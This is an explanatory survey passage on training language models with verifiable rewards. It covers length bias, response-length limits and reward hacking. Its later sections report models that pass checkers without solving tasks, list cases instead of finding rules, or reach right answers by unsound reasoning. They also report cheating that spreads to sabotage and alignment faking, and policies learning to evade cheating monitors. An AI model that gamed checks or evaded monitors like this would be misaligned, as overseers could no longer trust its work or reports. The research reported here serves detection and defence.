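The division can also shorten responses. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), an algorithm related to GRPO, makes training more stable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Both algorithms ignore changes that would move the policy too far in one update. GRPO applies this limit to each token, but GSPO applies it to the whole response, so it excludes all of a response's tokens together.

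According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, the usual settings drop wrong responses from the update more often than right ones, so right responses dominate it. Among right responses, the division favors short ones. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text under otherwise identical conditions, response length grew with GRPO and collapsed with GSPO.

Their remedy multiplies each response's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. They compared it with ordinary GSPO on two text models:

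| Model | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, corrected | AIME 2025, GSPO | AIME 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 59.2% | 76.3% |

The larger model had scored 57.2% before training, so ordinary GSPO had barely improved it on this test. For these models, the bias apparently made responses shorter than was useful.

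Even with the same algorithm, responses can grow or shrink depending on the training problems. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image model with GSPO on one set of science and chart questions, its responses shrank sharply, but they grew when the team added mathematics problems that need more reasoning. Chance and software settings also affect length. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO runs that differed in their data seed, which controls the random choices about training data, ended with average lengths from 652 to 2,264 tokens. Nohara and colleagues found that responses grew steadily when they used each large batch of responses for a single update, but that responses shrank and scores fell when they split each batch into many small updates.

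### The limit on response length

Every training run needs a maximum response length, because some responses would otherwise never end. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose that eight of sixteen responses are right, four are wrong, and four would be right but reach the token limit first. Those last four get an advantage of −1, so training makes such long attempts less likely. With a higher limit they would finish, twelve of the sixteen would be right, and their advantage would be +0.58. The limit therefore acts as a length penalty that is zero for responses that finish within it and equals the whole reward for those that don't.

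DeepSeek limited R1-Zero's responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 of its 10,400 training steps, then doubled the limit to 65,536. Both performance and response length jumped at that step, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Some of this may have required no learning, since responses that the old limit would have cut off could now reach an answer. But the jump shows that the old limit had been restricting length, so DeepSeek's choice of limit partly determined how long the responses became.

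DAPO, the GRPO variant that several of the length-penalty studies built on, includes two ways to treat overlong responses more gently. One leaves cut-off responses out of the update so that a promising attempt isn't penalized for running out of room, but rambling responses then go unpenalized too. An experiment by Nohara and colleagues suggests that leaving out long responses can also make responses longer. They tried an existing method that trains only on the eight shortest of sixteen responses, which should have shortened responses but lengthened them. The researchers suspect that this deprived the policy of long wrong answers as examples of what to avoid.

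DAPO's other method is a penalty that grows as a response nears the limit. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions, uses a limit of 8,192 tokens and starts the penalty after 6,144. A response of 7,168 tokens loses 0.5, and one that reaches the limit loses 1. This discourages long responses before they reach the limit, and most responses are short enough to avoid the penalty.

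This is still a length term, and GRPO can magnify it. If fifteen right answers stay below 6,144 tokens and a sixteenth right answer takes 6,200, the sixteenth loses less than 0.03 of reward but gets an advantage of about −3.87. DAPO avoids this case by discarding groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, but a designer who uses the penalty without that rule is not protected from it.

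A paper can therefore describe a reward for accuracy and format while its training setup contains strong incentives on length. Even Liu, Yin and colleagues, who aimed to remove length bias from the formula, deducted up to 0.3 from the reward for responses that came close to the length limit.

### Which length works best

The premise is that *useful* length develops, so it matters whether a policy trained without a length term ends up at a good length. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics, varying only the method and strength of length control, and compared the resulting policies' accuracy with their average length. They did the same for programming with one of the models.

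In most cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then leveled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best policy with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the policy without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. Dividing the loss by each response's length can't explain the extra tokens, because the run without a penalty used DAPO's loss, which weights every token in a group equally.

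The pattern held when the researchers doubled the response limit during testing from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the policies with long responses weren't simply running out of space. It also held when they compared policies after equal computing time instead of equal training steps, which rules out unequal computing time as the explanation. However, each length comes from a different penalty, and a penalty might affect accuracy in ways other than through length.

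Two of the models were exceptions on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests. Their accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. The best length apparently depends on the difficulty of the problem, and a policy trained without a length term in its reward may write too much for ordinary problems and still too little for the hardest.

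Nohara and colleagues also sampled 16 or 64 answers to each mathematics problem and checked whether the most common answer was right. The share of problems that passed this check kept rising with response length even where average accuracy had stopped rising. Suppose that with short responses a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, usually giving the same wrong answer to the second. With longer responses, it might solve both 55% of the time. Average accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, but the most common answer is now right on both problems instead of one. Someone who samples many answers and takes a vote should therefore prefer longer responses than someone who samples only one.

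DeepSeek has since added length to the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists a length penalty alongside the answer check and the language reward for reasoning tasks. The company reduced the penalty for Speciale, an experimental version meant to explore extended thinking, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek evidently sets length according to a model's purpose.

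### When the reasoning disappears

Reasoning can also disappear when the reward has no length term. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO on questions about sound came to give responses with almost no length, apparently because it could earn the reward for a right answer without reasoning first.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) describe a similar collapse in more detail in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They gave Qwen3-8B a research goal and two ideas, and asked which idea had scored better on a benchmark. The reward was +3 for the right choice and −3 for the wrong one. The model could also gain or lose half a point for its reasoning tags and another half for the word "Answer:". They trained it with DAPO, without a length term.

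After about 23,000 steps, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to 9 tokens, just enough for the tags and the answer, and stayed there, while the reward returned to its earlier level.

The limit of 3,600 tokens may have contributed to the collapse. A response that reached the limit before answering would have scored −3 at best. A quick guess in the right format scores 4 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, for an average of 1. Once responses had grown too long to finish within the limit, guessing scored higher on average than reasoning.

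The policy could stop reasoning and still earn reward because it only had to choose between two ideas. A guess between two ideas is right half the time, so training reinforces many short correct answers. AIME answers are far harder to guess, so a policy that stopped reasoning there would lose nearly all its reward.

Luck alone doesn't explain the recovery, though. Mule and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%, while this run scored 72.7%. The same model scored 77.1% after supervised training to name the winner without any reasoning. It could evidently judge the ideas well without writing out its reasoning, so doing so could add little to the reward.

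Mule and colleagues call the result reward hacking. It was a failure for them because they wanted explanations that people could read, though their reward had never included the explanation. The policy chose about as well as before with a tiny fraction of the tokens, which would have been an improvement for a designer who wanted only the choice.

The researchers tried to bring the reasoning back by penalizing responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthening the penalty for drift from the reference model. The policy then repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its answer. Training the model on 170 reasoning examples before starting reinforcement learning worked better. With DAPO, the model trained this way kept writing coherent explanations and scored 71.4%. With Dr. GRPO, it got the same score, but its reasoning shrank during training to superficial claims, such as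 saying one idea was more recent even when neither description gave a date.

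## How models satisfy an answer check without solving the problem

A policy that stops reasoning but still picks the better of two ideas has at least done the task. An answer check can also reward responses that haven't, in three ways. The checker may accept a wrong answer. The answer may be right although the reasoning is unsound. Or the answer may pass every test the checker runs without being what the problem asks for, as when a pupil asked to find the rule behind a sequence of numbers just copies out the sequence.

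A more thorough checker can catch wrong answers and answers that don't address the problem, but if it looks only at the answer, it can't detect bad reasoning behind a correct one.

### Wrong answers that pass

Huang and colleagues found that rules that compare an answer with a reference rarely accept a wrong answer on standard mathematics problems. But the false positives can follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because it allows a small relative error.

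Tests for programs accept more incorrect solutions, because no finite set of tests covers every input. On MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the base-model programs that an extended set of tests rejected. When researchers inspected programs like these, only about half were actually wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The attacker was searching for such fixes, whereas a policy in training benefits from one only if it happens to sample it.

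Formal proof is a much stricter check, but a model can still pass it without solving the intended problem. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translated the problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may solve a much easier problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some were statements with no real content, which inflate scores, and others were unprovable statements, which lower them.

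### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a check that a model can pass without attempting the problem. Each task describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule and accepts it if it labels every train correctly.

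A list of the eastbound trains by name also passes the answer check. The list is accurate, but it contains no pattern and can't be used to classify a new train. The prompt asks for a pattern in the trains' attributes, so listing names isn't a reasonable interpretation of the task.

The researchers exposed the shortcut by renaming all the trains and cars, leaving attributes such as colour unchanged, and checking the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names fails. The test needs only the model's output, so the researchers could use it on models whose weights and reasoning are secret. They gave each model 1,000 tasks, a quarter of them in the hardest tier.

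| Model | Trained with verifiable rewards | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
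| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. The table supports a weaker claim, because two of the three OLMo models had this training and took no shortcuts, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts. But lack of skill can't fully explain them, because GPT-4o failed almost all the hardest tasks without ever resorting to a list. OLMo-3.1 also began to take shortcuts after more of the same training that OLMo-3 32B had.

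The three rows for GPT-5 mini show one model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning led to more real rules and more lists. GPT-5 sometimes wrote a list in the form of a rule by naming particular cars inside it. The researchers read this as a sign that training encourages concealment, but the model may have used that form because the prompt asked for a rule.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and one with the stricter check after renaming. In the run rewarded by the original check, the model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while its score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. No gap appeared in the run rewarded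 by the stricter check. They ran each version only once, but the two runs differed only in the check used as the reward.

The stricter check is still hand-written code, so it needs no learned judge, but it leaves other loopholes open. A rule that described each eastbound train in full, by its attributes instead of its name, would still pass after the trains were renamed but fail on new trains. A designer could catch that by testing the rule on trains the model hasn't seen.

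### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for correct answers alone. Four annotators examined solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and sorted 131 faults into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another 21 were what the researchers call miracle steps, where the correct result simply appeared after confused or failed work.

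One test of where these results came from was to make the model answer without any working and look at its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, 64 random guesses would include it only 6.4% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other faults.

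Mang and colleagues suspect that the model remembered some answers from its original training. They acknowledge that the link is only a correlation, and the model may also have narrowed down the possible answers by partly understanding the problem. In either case, a model can reach an AIME answer without valid reasoning far more often than it would by guessing at random.

Larger models also reach correct answers by unsound reasoning. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had answered them correctly only by unsound reasoning, 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini had the same kind of fault. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the problems were chosen.

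Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in models' solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. A panel of language models flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. On the harder problems, the share of answers marked correct that used a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

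Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack also includes some sound reasoning. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, searched the nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so checking the product of the six primes proves the answer. A designer who wants correct answers therefore has no reason to object to the method, though someone testing a model's knowledge of number theory might.

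Ren and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the shortcuts, but they tested only finished models and did not train any to check this. Some of their results fit this explanation poorly. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, took the most shortcuts. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer than older ones, and the rate for Claude Opus fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the next.

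### Random mistakes and mistakes a policy can learn

A checker's mistakes do most harm when the policy can learn to cause them. Let $f^+$ be the false positive rate and $f^-$ the false negative rate. If the mistakes are random, a wrong answer earns $f^+$ on average and a right one earns $1 - f^-$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - f^+ - f^-$$

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers receive 0.7 more reward than wrong ones on average, instead of 1 more. Training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If this difference, $J$, is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

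Experiments mostly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the problems, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Tolerance for wrong rewards varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although $J$ was still well above zero. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drift, random mistakes in the rewards reduced final accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

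If a checker makes systematic mistakes on responses with a certain feature, a policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted responses with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A feature that triggered the mistake only half the time caused no comparable loss. The loss depended on how often the policy produced the feature before training and how much reward it gained from it.

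A checker's systematic mistake does less harm if the policy can't trigger it. In one study, inadequate MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and the false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. A checker's error rate alone is a poor guide to the risk, because a rare mistake that follows a simple pattern can do more damage than a common random one.

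### Measuring the damage exactly

The damage done by a flawed reward is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the true score of every response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where the true score can be computed. In this task, code allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers can calculate exactly which ones determined each decision. The model has to explain the decision, and its true score is highest when it cites all of those features and no others.

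Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on either the exact score or one of seven kinds of flawed reward. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The table shows the true score after training for some of the rewards, averaged where there were two runs.

| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
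| Exact score with 5% random error per feature | 0.821 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 15% random error per feature | 0.663 |
| Credit for citing enough features, no penalty for extra ones | 0.653 |

The model can exploit the last reward because it doesn't penalize citing extra features. By the end of training, the model was citing about eight of the ten features, compared with about four under the exact score. A length bonus encourages the same kind of padding. In one run, the flawed reward was 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667.

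The reward for a correct decision resembles a narrow reward, but it failed less visibly. Nearly every response gave the right decision, so the scores within each group were equal and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The model's explanations were about as good as before.

Random error of 15% per feature left the model worse than it started, which complicates the simple theory. That is a lot of noise, since it changes the features credited in about 80% of responses. The language model judge did no measurable harm, but this was a single short run.

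Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with other software, models and settings. The overgenerous reward lowered the true score in all ten repeats, and the loss was more than twice its standard error in seven. The losses were smaller than in the original runs, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 against 0.218, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. If designers must choose, the researchers recommend a checker that is too strict over one that is too generous, because the policy learned to exploit the generous rewards, while the strict ones only weakened the training signal.

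### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a flawed check makes a policy worse. Let $a$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts and $h$ the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then $a(1-h)$, assuming that the checker never rejects a correct one. As training raises $a$, correctness falls whenever

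$$a\,\dot h > (1-h)\,\dot a$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers make up more of what the checker accepts. The right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more responses overall. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up, but correct responses have fallen from 40% to 36%.

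Two effects influence the share of accepted responses that are wrong. First, wrong responses that pass the check contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are among accepted responses, so the more there are, the more strongly training reinforces them. Second, a change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted wrong responses more or less likely relative to correct ones, depending on how the model represents the task.

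The researchers tested this on a small Qwen model that had to replace digits in a sequence. The checker looked only at the last two digits, so the model could pass by copying a hint in the prompt that had a wrong beginning and the right ending. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples in which 30% of responses were correct and 30% copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the researchers had already taught the model to copy the hint, the experiment shows how completely training can favour a known shortcut, but not how likely a model is to discover one.

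A designer watching this run would have seen a nearly perfect reward. Moya and colleagues prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. The prompts, responses and rewards would be identical if every accepted response were correct, so no procedure that relies only on them can tell the two cases apart. The proof allows for any possible pattern of correctness among the accepted responses, so a person or model that reads the responses and has knowledge of the task from outside the check might still detect the problem.

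### Whether training creates the hacking

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates reward hacking or only preserves what the base model already did. In the idealized version of training that Mroueh analyses, training raises the probability of wrong responses that pass the check by the same factor as right ones, so if one in ten accepted responses to a problem was wrong before training, one in ten is still wrong afterwards.

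In some experiments, the trained model seems to have inherited its shortcuts from the base model. In the study of inadequate MBPP tests, the base model had apparently already been writing the same wrong programs. In other experiments, training seems to have made a rare shortcut much more common. An open benchmark of training interventions used Qwen3-4B and programming problems with a deliberate loophole in the tests. The model exploited the loophole in 0.09% of responses before training and in about 79% afterwards.

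At the starting rate of 0.09%, about one response in 1,100 contains the exploit. The benchmark used 256 responses per step, so one would appear roughly every four steps. On a hard problem, that response might be the only one in its group of 16 to pass, which would give it an advantage of up to 3.87. The base model already used the exploit, but so rarely that a developer who tested it on a few hundred problems could easily have missed it.

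Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They kept the number of accepted errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Whether the checker accepts the same wrong answer on every problem matters because all the problems use the same parameters. If it accepts "11" on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, training makes "11" more likely on the first and less likely on the rest, and much of that decrease carries over to the first. If it accepts "11" everywhere, training on the other problems doesn't make "11" less likely. Before training, 12.8% of accepted responses were wrong. After training, the share fell to 2.5% when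 each problem had a different wrong answer. When all 64 had the same one, it averaged 16.0%, though it varied widely between runs. The difference was larger under GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with different wrong answers and rose by 66 with the same one. When each problem had its own copy of the model, using the same wrong answer for all of them made no difference.

This would fit the larger experiments, where inadequate MBPP tests let through a different wrong program for each task, while the benchmark's loophole worked on every problem. Li and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a full-sized language model.

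### From passing tests to other misconduct

Reward hacking has the most practical importance in programming, because companies use models as programmers and a model with access to a computer may be able to change the tests as well as the program. Models have learned to pass tests without solving the task, both in deliberately flawed environments and in ordinary development.

Learning to cheat on training tasks can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in programming environments taken from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, including cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers'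 aims, and trying to sabotage research on AI safety. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misconduct. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the misconduct too, although the model still learned to cheat. This suggests that the misconduct came from what cheating had come to mean to the model, not just from the habit of cheating. The researchers deliberately gave the model knowledge about cheating, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has this result. But it does suggest that rewarding false positives may make a model less trustworthy in general, as well as wasting some training.

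### Stricter checks and audits

The easiest fix is to improve the checking rules. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of MBPP tests removed about half of the false positives in one study. In another, closing loopholes in the graders for agent tasks reduced successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of legitimate solutions. These repairs don't require a learned judge in the reward, but they fix only the faults that someone has found.

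The benefit of repairing a checker also depends on which errors are removed, not just how many. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers from their multiplication checker. Removing the one wrong answer shared by all the problems led to 98.7% accuracy after training, while removing scattered wrong answers led to 90.9%. With a larger learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

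A designer can also audit a sample of accepted responses with a more reliable method. Moya and colleagues corrected each update to make the errors found by auditing less likely, without slowing the rise in acceptance. Their Qwen model got 97.2% of new prompts right when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were, compared with 2.2% for plain GRPO. A small sample was enough because the audits were always accurate and nearly all the errors came from the same trick. It would be much less effective against many rare tricks.

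Egashira and colleagues had less success with a reliable checker used only at certain steps. Gupta and Joshi report that a reliable check at every tenth step was enough when the policy would otherwise have stalled. Preventing a collapse required a check at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the ordinary checker.

Audits bring judgement back into training, but that judgement need not come from a learned model. The policy has no reward model to exploit if people or a slower exact check do the auditing, but it can learn to exploit a language model used as the auditor.

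### Monitors

A monitor is a separate system that checks each response for cheating. When it flags a response, training can either lower the response's reward (a penalty) or remove the response from the update (screening). Both methods were tested on the benchmark with the programming loophole, using a perfect monitor that had access to the true test results. The penalty reduced exploitation from about 79% to almost zero, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The models trained with these methods also both solved more ordinary problems than a model trained without the loophole.

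Imperfect monitors gave mixed results across three runs of each setup. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one of the three penalty runs. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time, but the model did not learn to cheat in any of the penalty runs that used it. A language model judge was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on the judge gave some protection because it caught most of the cheating, but it flagged so much honest work that the model became a worse programmer. When the researchers used the judge for screening, the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs.

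A 90% accurate monitor can fail to deter cheating if the penalty is too small. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for its format, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. A cheating response therefore scored 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, for an average of 0.8, while an honest but wrong response scored 0.5. A penalty above 3.33 would have removed that advantage, but it would also have taken more points from any honest solution the monitor flagged.

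Using a probe or a language model judge to monitor for cheating adds a learned model to the reward, which a narrow reward was meant to avoid. Unlike a reward model, the monitor can only lower the reward, so a response that evades it earns no more than it would have without a monitor. But the policy can still learn to evade it. In the runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. In one of these runs, responses grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at detecting cheating in long responses.

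### Scoring the reasoning

When wrong reasoning leads to a right answer, only checking the reasoning can catch the error. Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a learned reward model that scores the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric for that problem. On AIME 2024, the resulting model produced at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on answers alone. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the model writing out more of its working.

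This fully reintroduces learned judgement. Of the solutions that received the reward model's top score, 17.6% were unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the reward model, and judged the final results, so some of the improvement could come from the new model learning Gemini's preferences. A comparison with human annotations found no sign that Gemini favoured the new model's solutions. But training lasted only 200 steps, and the fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues tested seemed reliable until about step 450.
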